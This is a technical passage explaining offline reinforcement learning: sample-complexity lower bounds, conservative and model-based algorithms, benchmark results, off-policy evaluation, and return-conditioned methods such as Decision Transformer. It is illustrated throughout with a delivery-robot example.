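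Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in d known features and that the log varies all the features as evenly as possible. Under these favourable assumptions, an agent could easily learn the function for a one-step task, but they prove that for a task with H steps it needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

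In one hard example with d features, each step has d/2 states that the log covers and one that it omits. Under the linear formula, the omitted state's value is √(d/2) times that of each of the others. The agent can infer the missing value from the others, but doing so multiplies its error by √(d/2). The inferred value becomes part of the target for the previous step, where the error grows by the same factor again. With eight features, the error doubles at every step and grows about a millionfold over 20 steps, so the agent needs around a trillion samples to compensate.

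The example depends on a log that covers all the features but omits states that the evaluated policy visits. If a similar policy had produced the log, the error would grow much more slowly. In Wang and colleagues' bound for this case, the squared error can grow at each step by a factor that depends on the distribution shift. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 compounds to about 7, and a factor of 4 compounds to about a trillion.

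Another proposed way to avoid this problem is a condition called completeness. It requires that an exact temporal-difference update to any Q-function the model can represent gives another function the model can represent. This is much more demanding than requiring the model to represent the correct Q-function. A more flexible model does not necessarily meet the condition, because adding a single function to the set it can represent can break it.

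In 2019 Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that even data that covers every policy would not be enough without such a condition. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). In their example, concentrability is at most 16 and the agent has to choose between two candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct for every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

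Leaving out discounting, the agent's only real decision is between a sure payoff of 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there either to a prize of 1 or to nothing. The example has two versions:

- In one, the gamble can reach half of the intermediate states, and each of these leads to the prize a quarter of the time. The sure payoff is better.
- In the other, the gamble can reach only a quarter of the states, but each leads to the prize half the time. The gamble is better.

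The log samples all the intermediate states evenly, including those that no policy can reach. The prize therefore follows 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of these samples in one version and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 in the other. The outcomes of the unreachable states also have the same overall frequencies in both versions, and the log omits the one reward that would distinguish them. The agent can learn the difference only by seeing the same state more than once, which rarely happens when there are many states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because irrelevant states in the log hide the relevant ones. An online agent could tell the versions apart by taking the gamble a few dozen times and counting the prizes.

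The cube root of even a trillion states is only 10,000. But the number of possible camera images is practically unlimited, and learning with a neural network is supposed to make the number of states irrelevant. The result shows that these two premises alone cannot guarantee such independence from the number of states in general.

Logs in practice come from someone's policy, so they cannot contain unreachable states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a second bound for such logs. The number of samples must grow either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with concentrability or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The examples behind both bounds rely on random transitions. If every action has a predictable result, as in many simulated puzzles, it is enough that the candidate value functions include the right one and the log covers every policy. Completeness also removes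 the barrier, as does a stricter coverage condition that requires the log to include every possible next state often enough.

Both bounds also treat the log as a collection of separate transitions. In the gambling example, the log includes some gambles but seldom shows what happened next from the same state, which a log of whole trajectories would show. In 2021 the researchers left open whether trajectories help in general.

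### When the data collector doesn't know the task

These examples involve large numbers of states or an awkward choice of features. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, found a difficulty that remains when the agent can keep every value in a table. They assume that someone must choose the behaviour policy before knowing anything about the environment and cannot change it as results come in. This happens when a safety board has to approve an experiment in advance. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, coming within ε of the best return then takes at least on the order of

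A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes, even with the best possible choice of behaviour policy.

The proof uses a problem that works like a six-digit combination lock, where one wrong digit spoils the attempt. If nobody knows the combination, the best plan to fix in advance is to pick digits at random, which opens the lock on average once in a million attempts. An agent that sees whether each digit worked and adapts its next attempt needs at most about 60 attempts, because it can find the digits one at a time.

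The number of episodes needed stays manageable if either the horizon or the number of states is small. It also stays manageable if the researcher can start from any state and try any action, because they then don't have to find the sequence of actions that leads to a state before testing what happens there. A simulator can allow this, but few physical systems do.

Xiao and colleagues show that starting from a good policy does not, in general, avoid the problem. If all one knows is that the behaviour policy is close to optimal, halving its gap to optimal can still take exponentially many episodes. For example, a driver may get nearly the best return without ever taking the better route.

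The coverage coefficient C* explains why a log can be useful even when its average return is low. For random attempts at the lock, C* is a million, because the optimal policy always enters all six digits correctly, while the log shows this once in a million attempts. If someone who knows the combination makes 1% of the attempts, C* falls to 100 or less, however poor the other 99% are.

Kumar and colleagues show what such a log is worth. They analysed an algorithm that lowers its value estimates where data are thin, for tasks in which no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total. Up to logarithmic factors, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most about

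√(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

where N is the number of logged transitions and H is the effective horizon. A log with a C* of 100 therefore needs 50 times as many transitions as one with a C* of 2 for the same guarantee. The log does not have to cover bad policies at all, which is a great improvement on the older guarantees. But the bound still grows with the number of states, so it offers little reassurance to a robot that learns from camera images.

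Real logs may contain less good behaviour than benchmarks suggest. Xiao and colleagues found that nearly all published successes of offline reinforcement learning used data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such data unrealistic and warn that it favours algorithms that stay close to the log. Some newer dataset collections, including the one by Park and colleagues, also contain random exploration. The criticism applies less to logs from hospitals and car fleets, where most people were trying to do the job well, though they may never have tried the treatment or route that would have worked best.

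## How offline algorithms keep to what the data supports

In the last section, a neural network gave the closed ramp a value of 1.3, and Q-learning passed that error back to Dock A. Offline algorithms have four main ways to prevent this. They can restrict the actions the policy chooses, lower the values of unsupported actions, avoid looking up those values, or learn a model of the environment and penalise its uncertain predictions.

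### Staying close to the logged actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) changes the Q-learning update only by restricting the maximum in r + γ max Q(s′, a′) to actions that the log contains in state s′. At the Junction, this excludes the ramp, so the maximum is 1 and Dock A gets its correct value of 0.9. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that BCQ finds the best policy that uses only logged actions if each action always has the same result and the log consists of whole trajectories. From any logged state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

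With camera images or continuous steering, hardly any state appears twice in the log, so the agent cannot look up which actions the drivers took in its current state. BCQ instead trains a generative model to propose n actions like those the drivers took in similar states. A second network can adjust each proposal by at most Φ, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value. This is behavioural cloning when n is 1 and Φ is 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

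The protection depends on how accurate the generative model is. If the model mistakenly proposes the ramp 1% of the time and the agent draws ten candidates, the ramp is among them in about 10% of decisions, and the agent chooses it each time because its value of 1.3 is the highest. Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on a log from a simulated expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise in its other actions. BCQ still did much better than this demonstrator, while cloning and standard reinforcement learning did poorly.

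Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler method. They took TD3, a standard online algorithm for continuous actions, and added a cloning term to the objective that its policy maximises:

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises distance from the logged action a. TD3+BC changes only one line of TD3's code and rescales the state features, yet it matched the more elaborate algorithms of its time.

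Suppose the delivery robot chooses an exit by its steering angle, with the Customer at +1, the ramp at 0 and the Store room at −1. The log has one trip to the Customer and one to the Store room, so the average penalty is 2 for either of those exits and only 1 for the ramp, which lies halfway between them. The ramp therefore scores highest whatever the value of λ. If every logged trip had gone to the Customer, that exit would score λ and the ramp 1.3λ − 1, so the robot would avoid the ramp as long as λ was below about 3.3.

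### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual temporal-difference loss:

α[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the logged actions in s]

The sum runs over all actions. Its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the estimated values of whichever actions look best. The second term pushes the values of the logged actions back up.

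At the Junction, where the three values start at 0, 1 and 1.3, about half the downward push is on the ramp. Observed rewards keep the two logged exits near their true values, but the ramp isn't in the log, so no reward counters the push and its value keeps falling. With α = 0.1 and a table of values, the Store room exit settles at about 0.04 and the Customer exit at 0.96, which gives Dock A a value of 0.86. The agent slightly undervalues the right route but still takes it.

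Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The required α shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimates for individual logged actions can still be too high, as the Store room's is here. To simplify the proof, they assumed that the log contains every action in every state it covers, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the ramp. In their experiments, CQL often reached two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on logs that mixed several kinds of behaviour.

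### Never looking up an unlogged action

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never uses the value of an unlogged action during training. IQL approximates the value of the best logged action with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. An ordinary average over the logged actions would also avoid unlogged ones, but it would give the Junction the clone's value of 0.5.

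For each logged action, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). The expectile is the V(s) that minimises the average of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Logged values above V(s) therefore have weight τ, and those below it have weight 1 − τ. At the Junction, the values 0 and 1 are equally frequent, so the loss is

½τ(1 − V)² + ½(1 − τ)V²

Setting the derivative to zero gives τ(1 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V = τ. With τ = 0.5, the Junction is worth 0.5, the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, it is worth 0.9, and Dock A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the clone and 0.9 for the best policy. The network may still assign the ramp a value of 1.3, but no training target uses that number.

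As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. The less often the drivers took that action, the higher τ must be for V to get close. If only one trip in a hundred had turned towards the Customer, the Junction's value would be 0.08 at τ = 0.9, and raising that value to 0.9 would require a τ of about 0.999. A higher τ also makes training harder, so Kostrikov and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

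An expectile can also overestimate an action's value when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose again that customers are at home for half of all deliveries, so the Customer exit is worth 0.5. Taking an expectile over delivery outcomes with τ = 0.9 would give it a value of 0.9. IQL avoids this by applying the expectile only across actions. It fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) with a separate squared-error loss, which averages over chance outcomes.

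IQL obtains its policy by weighted cloning, with the weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). The Customer exit's Q is higher than the Store room's by 1, so its weight is e^β times as large. With β = 3, which Kostrikov and colleagues used for simulated walking robots, the delivery robot takes the Customer exit 95% of the time. With β = 10, their setting for mazes, it almost always does. The ramp is not in the log, so the policy has no example of it to copy. Unlike the weighted cloning described earlier, IQL scores each action separately, so it does not penalise the drive from Dock A even though that trip ended in the Store room. Some robot policies instead take such a score as an input, as a later section explains.

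### Penalising what a learned model does not know

Another approach is to learn a model that predicts the next state and reward, and let the agent practise inside it. The model can be wrong about the ramp too, and the agent will then head for an imaginary reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by subtracting a penalty from every reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

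Here u estimates the model's error. Yu and colleagues train several networks on the same log, each predicting a range of outcomes, and set u to the widest of these ranges.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1.3 on the ramp with u = 0.8, and λ is 1. The ramp then scores 0.5, and the robot chooses the Customer exit if u is fairly low there. If the networks underestimated the uncertainty on the ramp and u were only 0.1, the ramp would score 1.2 and the robot would take it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of u has no theoretical guarantee.

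*MOReL* (2020) classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown and gives every unknown pair the same large negative reward, so the robot avoids the ramp however promising it looks. MOPO's softer penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps if it can gain enough from them.

That freedom helps when the log comes from a different task. Yu and colleagues took the log of a simulated cheetah that had learned to run, and rescored it to reward jumping. MOPO averaged 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged trajectory and 1,070 for the best method without a model. MOPO did less well when the logged behaviour was uniform, scoring 18 on one such walking task against 81 for a method that penalises departures from the behaviour policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted MOPO for physical robots.

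### What pessimism guarantees

CQL and the two model-based methods are forms of pessimism: they lower value estimates where data are thin, so that the policy prefers supported actions. A short argument shows why this helps. Let J(π) be a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) the agent's estimate. Suppose the estimate is never too high, and is too low by at most b(π). The agent picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate, so for every other policy π

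J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − b(π)

The agent therefore does at least as well as any policy π, minus the uncertainty about π. Uncertainty about other policies does not affect this guarantee. In MOPO, b(π) is 2λ times the expected total model error under π, provided u is an upper bound on the error. Without pessimism, the first inequality fails. For example, Q-learning estimated a value of 1.17 for a route from Dock A that earned nothing.

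In effect, the agent should do about as well as the best policy that the data cover. The data cover the optimal policy if the coverage coefficient C* is low, and they usually cover the behaviour policy, so a pessimistic agent should seldom do much worse than the drivers. In problems small enough to count visits, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the log records an action in a state, so four times as many visits halve the penalty. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) points out that such a penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed. The paper also proves that, for problems with a linear structure, the resulting algorithm is essentially the best possible in the worst case.

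The guarantee is uninformative for a route nobody tried, because b(π) is too large. Even if the ramp were open and led to a better customer, a sufficiently pessimistic robot would never use it.

### When the untried action is better

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this drawback with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the log contains only plays of that machine. They trained an ensemble of reward models on the log, and the models' predictions were close together for the first machine but about ten times as far apart for the second. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine, however good the second one is.

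The alternative agent trains on all the ensemble's guesses and remembers what has happened so far. It learns to try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better one. Suppose it spends ten of its 100 plays on the trial. If the second machine never pays, the agent loses about five payouts, but if it pays 90% of the time, the agent gains about 40.

Ni and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots with an algorithm called NEUBAY and compared it with pessimistic methods on 33 datasets:

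| Type of dataset | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Poor behaviour | 11 | 5 |
| Medium behaviour, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium behaviour, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 across the main group of walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. In mazes it was far behind, at 28.8 against 64.9. Adding a strong penalty to NEUBAY made it significantly worse on six of eight datasets with poor behaviour, which supports the objection. But on one hopping task, a penalty raised its score from 54 to 106.

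NEUBAY also needs other safeguards against inflated values. It stops an imagined trajectory when the model's uncertainty exceeds its highest level on the logged data. Trajectories often run for 64 to 512 steps before that, which makes the training target depend more on predicted rewards and less on the value estimate at the end. With a discount of 0.99, that final estimate is weighted at 53% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512. When Ni and colleagues stopped the trajectories earlier, value estimates became inflated and many scores fell almost to zero.

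*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also argues that pessimism may harm generalisation, citing evidence that offline agents generalise better when data cover more states and actions. Pessimistic methods can still generalise to some extent, since MOPO learned to jump from a log of running. The deeper disagreement is whether to optimise for the worst environment consistent with the log, as a pessimistic agent does, or for the average across such environments, as Ni and colleagues' agent does. Their approach suits a robot that can check a ramp and turn back. A hospital has much less freedom to try an untested treatment, and a patient who gets only one treatment gains nothing from what the agent learns by trying it.

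### More expressive policies

A large log often contains several ways of acting in the same state, and the squared penalty in TD3+BC pulls the policy toward their average. Newer methods therefore use generative models as policies. In *flow matching*, a network learns to turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. During training, it is given a point partway between noise x₀ and a logged action x₁, and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. The trained policy can take either exit at the Junction without averaging the two.

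It is harder to make such a policy prefer high values, because the training signal has to pass back through every step, which is slow and often unstable. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid this by leaving the flow policy as a pure clone. A second policy turns the noise z into an action in a single step, and they train it to minimise

−Q(s, π(s, z)) + α‖π(s, z) − clone(s, z)‖²

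The penalty compares each action with what the clone would do given the same noise, so it no longer pulls the policy towards the average of the logged actions. At the Junction, the clone takes each exit for half the noise values. Switching from the Store room to the ramp gains 1.3 in estimated value but adds a penalty of α, so any α above 1.3 keeps the robot off the ramp. Switching from the Store room to the Customer gains only 1 and adds a penalty of 4α, because the angles differ by 2. An α large enough to keep the robot off the ramp therefore also makes it copy the clone's mistake of going to the Store room.

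This example is unusually awkward because the ramp lies between the two good angles. Rejection sampling would solve it by drawing several actions from the clone and taking the one with the highest Q. Ten draws would include the Customer exit 99.9% of the time, and an exact clone would never produce the ramp.

Flow Q-Learning does better on most realistic tasks. Park and colleagues tested it on 50 simulated tasks from OGBench. With the same flow networks, Flow Q-Learning succeeded in 44% of attempts on average, compared with 29% for training through all the steps and 16% for weighted cloning.

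### What the benchmark scores mean

For these tests, researchers add rewards to OGBench's reward-free datasets. *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) describes how five tasks share one dataset, with each task rewarding a different goal. The data come from undirected play or navigation, so plain cloning has little chance of reaching a particular goal. The table gives success rates in per cent from Park and colleagues' experiments. ReBRAC is a later method of the same type as TD3+BC.

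| Tasks | Cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | Flow Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 11 | 53 | 81 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 4 | 26 | 9 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Four-legged robot with a football | 1 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 5 | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 29 |
| Robot arm, 4×4 button puzzle | 0 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
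| Average of all ten groups | 3 | 23 | 31 | 44 |

Offline reinforcement learning gets much more from these logs than copying does. But Flow Q-Learning is not always the best choice. ReBRAC beat it in the giant maze, and versions of rejection sampling beat it in the humanoid's large maze and on the 4×4 puzzle.

Newer methods have overtaken Flow Q-Learning. *Q-Flow* (2026) improves on it by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 31 in the giant maze, but still struggles with the two-cube task and with a version of the 4×4 puzzle with fewer rewards. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 68 on six representative tasks, where Flow Q-Learning scores 47 and SORL, a strong rival, scores 63. According to *DeFlow* (2026), comparisons with SORL are uneven because SORL tries several step counts and can pick the best of several candidate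 actions. More expressive value networks have produced less consistent gains. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds them competitive with existing methods but not uniformly better.

Most earlier papers used D4RL, a benchmark from 2020. Its scores set a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100, and a learned policy can exceed 100. Kostrikov and colleagues' results from 2021 give these averages:

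| Method | Nine walking and running datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 52 | 17 |
| Cloning the best 10% of the data | 74 | 22 |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 27 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 |

The walking and running datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, so an agent can do almost as well by copying the best of them as by learning values. A high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a method can improve on its data. The larger mazes contain few or no such trajectories and distinguish between methods much better.

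*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024, meaning they no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. Some tasks still do. On a set of 12 tasks with a simulated hand, Park and colleagues found that ReBRAC led with 59 and Flow Q-Learning scored 52, barely above cloning at 48. Comparisons across older papers need particular care because D4RL has several versions. Kostrikov and colleagues found that two earlier papers had compared their own scores on one version with rivals' lower scores on another.

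### Choosing a policy without running it

Each of these methods has a setting, such as Φ in BCQ, α in CQL or τ in IQL, that controls how far the policy may depart from the log. An engineer cannot choose its value by testing the policy on held-out rows, because those rows record only what happened after the drivers' actions.

Offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings and implementation details. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed single details of IQL and found five changes that each cut its total score by 14% to 17%, including setting the expectile too high and not rescaling the rewards. Park and colleagues had to tune α in Flow Q-Learning for each environment, and the best value depended on how suboptimal the data were. Fujimoto and Gu found that, with every offline algorithm they tested, a policy with a good average score could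 still fail badly in some episodes, and its performance depended on exactly when training stopped. An engineer training a policy online could go back to an earlier version or train for longer, but one training offline would learn of the problem only after deployment.

Benchmark studies usually avoid the difficulty by testing in the simulator. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY on its final performance in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. Published scores therefore show what a method can achieve with well-chosen settings, and someone who has only a log may do worse. Several recent papers, including *Flow Q-Learning*, at least report results after a fixed amount of training instead of picking the best point afterwards.

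Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from a log that other policies produced. One standard technique, importance sampling, weights each trip by the new policy's probability of making it divided by the drivers' probability. Suppose the new policy takes the Customer exit 95% of the time, while the drivers took it half the time. The Customer trip has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and the Store room trip 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If the Customer trip returns 0.9 and the Store room trip returns 0, the estimate is (1.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0)/2 = 0.855, which is the policy's true expected return.

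Importance sampling becomes unreliable on long tasks because the weights multiply. If a trip had 20 such junctions, taking the favoured exit every time would give it a weight of about 376,000, but the drivers would do this only once in a million trips. Most logs would contain no such trip and would give far too low an estimate, while the rare log that contained one would usually give far too high an estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues add that importance sampling requires knowing how likely the drivers were to take each action, and that it works poorly when actions have many dimensions. It also cannot assess the ramp, because a policy that always takes it gets an estimate of 0 whether the ramp is closed or leads to a prize.

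The alternative is to learn a Q-function for the policy under evaluation. This avoids multiplying weights but brings back extrapolation error. For a policy that takes the ramp, the network's estimate from Dock A is again 1.17, so an engineer who chose the policy with the highest estimate could choose one that takes the closed ramp. Wang and colleagues' exponential lower bound, described in the previous section, applies to this kind of evaluation.

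CQL's penalty can turn the estimate into a lower bound. The bound is useful as a safety check, since a policy whose lower bound exceeds the drivers' average return is probably worth trying. It is less useful for ranking policies. Suppose one policy has a true value of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.5, and another has a true value of 0.7 and a lower bound of 0.6. Ranking them by lower bound, the engineer will pick the worse one. The bound also holds only if α is large enough, and how large depends on quantities the engineer does not know.

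A team that can accept some risk can test a few candidate policies. If a policy succeeds half the time, ten attempts estimate its success rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A short trial will therefore expose a policy that heads for the ramp, but it won't reliably show which of two good policies is better.

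## Combining parts of different trajectories, and when this beats copying

In the delivery robot's log, the first trip covers Dock A to the Junction, and the second covers the Junction to the Customer. Neither trip runs all the way from Dock A to the Customer, but combining these two parts gives the full route. Stitching means joining parts of different trajectories into a path that no single trajectory contains.

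Temporal-difference learning stitches trajectories together as a by-product of its update. The maximum in the update covers every logged exit from the Junction, whichever trip it came from, so it includes the Customer exit, whose value of 1 comes from the second trip. As long as the algorithm keeps the ramp out of the calculation, Dock A therefore gets its correct value of 0.9, although no logged trip from there succeeded. A Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns of whole trips, would value Dock A at 0.

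Filtering cannot do this, because it discards the trip from Dock A. Every state and action on the stitched route is in the log, and only their sequence is new. Stitching therefore differs from generalising to new states, such as a Dock C that no trip visited.

However, the log is an easy test because it contains only one action at Dock A. Even a clone drives to the Junction, and weighted cloning reached a value of 0.86 from there. Suppose we add a third trip, from Dock A to a Depot, which also earns nothing. Weighted cloning now gives the two trips from Dock A the same weight, so it drives to the Depot half the time and its value falls to 0.43. Value learning gives the Depot 0 and the Junction 0.9, so it always chooses the Junction.

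### Asking for a high return

Return conditioning tries to get the benefits of reinforcement learning from supervised learning alone. It labels each logged step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory, usually without a discount. The policy then learns to predict the logged action from the state and this label, by minimising

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₜ)

where Rₜ is the return-to-go. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high return. The method learns no Q-function, so it has no value estimates for extrapolation error to inflate.

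The best-known version is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It feeds a recent history of returns-to-go, states and actions to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The agent subtracts each reward it earns from the target return. On nine walking and running datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for CQL. It was competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15 against CQL's 104.

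If the policy is given a target return of 1 at Dock A, it has no example to follow, because both logged trips from there have the label 0. If its only inputs are the current state and the target, it may still reach the Junction by repeating the logged moves, and the log does contain a trip through the Junction with the label 1. A policy that also takes the history as input has a further problem, because every logged trip that reached the Junction from Dock A went on to the Store room.

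Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, tested both kinds of policy on steering a simulated point around a wall. In an easy dataset, some trajectories led from the start to a place from which others continued to the goal. A policy without memory did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. Adding trajectories that led from the start in another direction, like the trip to the Depot, made the policy without memory fail too. TD3+BC also struggled on this harder dataset, so learning values does not guarantee stitching.

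Recent papers still report this problem. *QHyer* (2026) shows Decision Transformer entering the wrong part of a maze in which different policies recorded different sections. All failed trajectories there have the same return, so the return labels don't distinguish a useful first half from a useless one. *DaCe-DT* (2026) describes the same obstacle where two trajectories meet, because continuing along the better one requires a higher target return than the data support.

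### When a high return was only luck

Suppose one exit from the Junction always gives a return of 0.9, and another leads to a lottery that gives 1 on one visit in ten and 0 otherwise. Only lottery trips ever returned 1, so if the user asks for a return of 1, the agent always plays the lottery and gets 0.1 on average.

Asking for 0.9 would fix this example, but sometimes no target works. With unlimited data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the policy becomes

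π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where g is the requested return and β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the Customer exit pays 1 on 90% of trips, and the Store room exit pays 1 on 10%, when somebody there happens to want the parcel. The drivers took the Store room exit 90% of the time. If the user asks for 1, the agent takes the Customer exit with probability

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

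Its average return is 0.5, when it could be 0.9. Asking for a return of 0, the only other return in the log, makes it choose the Customer exit even less often. A Q-function avoids this mistake by averaging each exit's outcomes before comparing the exits.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) recreates the same problem in Connect Four. The opponent plays perfectly, except for a small chance of not blocking the rightmost column. An agent can win by sound play or by stacking four pieces in that column and hoping the opponent doesn't block, and both wins have the same return.

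Return conditioning does find a near-optimal policy under three conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, some trajectories from every starting state must achieve the requested return, and the target must fall by exactly the reward received at each step. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable target, the loss relative to the best policy is at most

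ε(1/α + 3)H²

ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, and α is the smallest share of trajectories from any starting state that achieve the target. For a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 1.3 out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01, the bound exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the loss disappears as long as α is above 0. With a target of 1 from Dock A, α is 0 because no trajectory from there achieves it.

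Trajectories with high returns may also be too rare to appear in any realistic log, but value learning needs only their individual transitions. In one experiment, a small goal region gave a reward and a larger ring around it gave a penalty. Random walks that reached the goal had usually lost more in the ring than they gained, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return. In the worst case the researchers constructed, the number of trajectories that return conditioning needs grows like 10^(H/2) for a task of H steps, or ten billion for 20 steps.

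The ranking can reverse when the dataset is small but good. With 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, Decision Transformer beat both TD3+BC and IQL. These two value-based methods recovered when the dataset contained 5,000 expert trajectories.

If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, Decision Transformer's return label just marks each trajectory as good or bad, and a filter can do that with less computation. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared Decision Transformer with filtered cloning on robot-arm tasks with this kind of reward, and on walking and running datasets whose rewards they moved to the end of each trajectory. Filtered cloning won on seven of the nine walking and running datasets, averaging 78.2 against 75.4 for Decision Transformer. It also won on both robot-arm tasks,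 with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. But training Decision Transformer only on the best walking and running trajectories lowered its average to 72.9, so it had probably learned something from the poor ones.

### Why more trips of the same kind do not help

A policy can also take a goal state as its extra input. During training, the goal for each logged action is a state that came later in the same trajectory. The delivery log therefore pairs Dock A with the Junction and the Store room as goals, but never with the Customer. If one driver always goes from Dock A to the Store room and another always goes from Dock B to the Customer, logging more of their trips will never pair Dock A with the Customer.

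In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) call the required ability combinatorial generalisation. The states and goals all appear in the training data, but the agent has to handle new pairs of them. The usual guarantees for supervised learning do not apply, because they cover only new examples from the training distribution, where these pairs have zero probability.

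Ghugare and colleagues found that the earlier maze tests, which had suggested that supervised methods could stitch, mostly used start and goal pairs that were already together in the training data. They collected new datasets in which each behaviour policy stayed in its own part of the maze, and tested routes between the parts. Decision Transformer and a simpler supervised method both performed poorly. Neither ten times as much data nor a deeper transformer helped Decision Transformer much.

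Their remedy adds the missing pairs to the training data. It groups similar states, finds another trajectory that passes near the original goal, and replaces the goal with a later state from that trajectory. In the delivery log, the drive from Dock A can have the Junction as its goal. The second trip also passes through the Junction and continues to the Customer, so the agent can learn that the same drive is the right action for reaching the Customer. Adding these pairs improved the simpler method on five of six maze tasks. But the remedy requires a reliable measure of which states are close, and each replacement joins only two trajectories.

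Several later repairs change the policy's inputs. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists methods that generate intermediate waypoints, vary how much history the policy sees, or relabel returns with Q-learning. With a shorter history, the delivery robot's policy would no longer see at the Junction that the robot came from Dock A. Relabelling would replace Dock A's return of 0 with its learned value, but this requires the Q-function that return conditioning was meant to avoid. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead has the policy maximise an estimated probability of reaching the goal, without temporal-difference updates. Such estimates can mislead. In preliminary attempts to correct returns across several tasks, *DaCe-DT* found false stitching points and targets that the agent could not reach.

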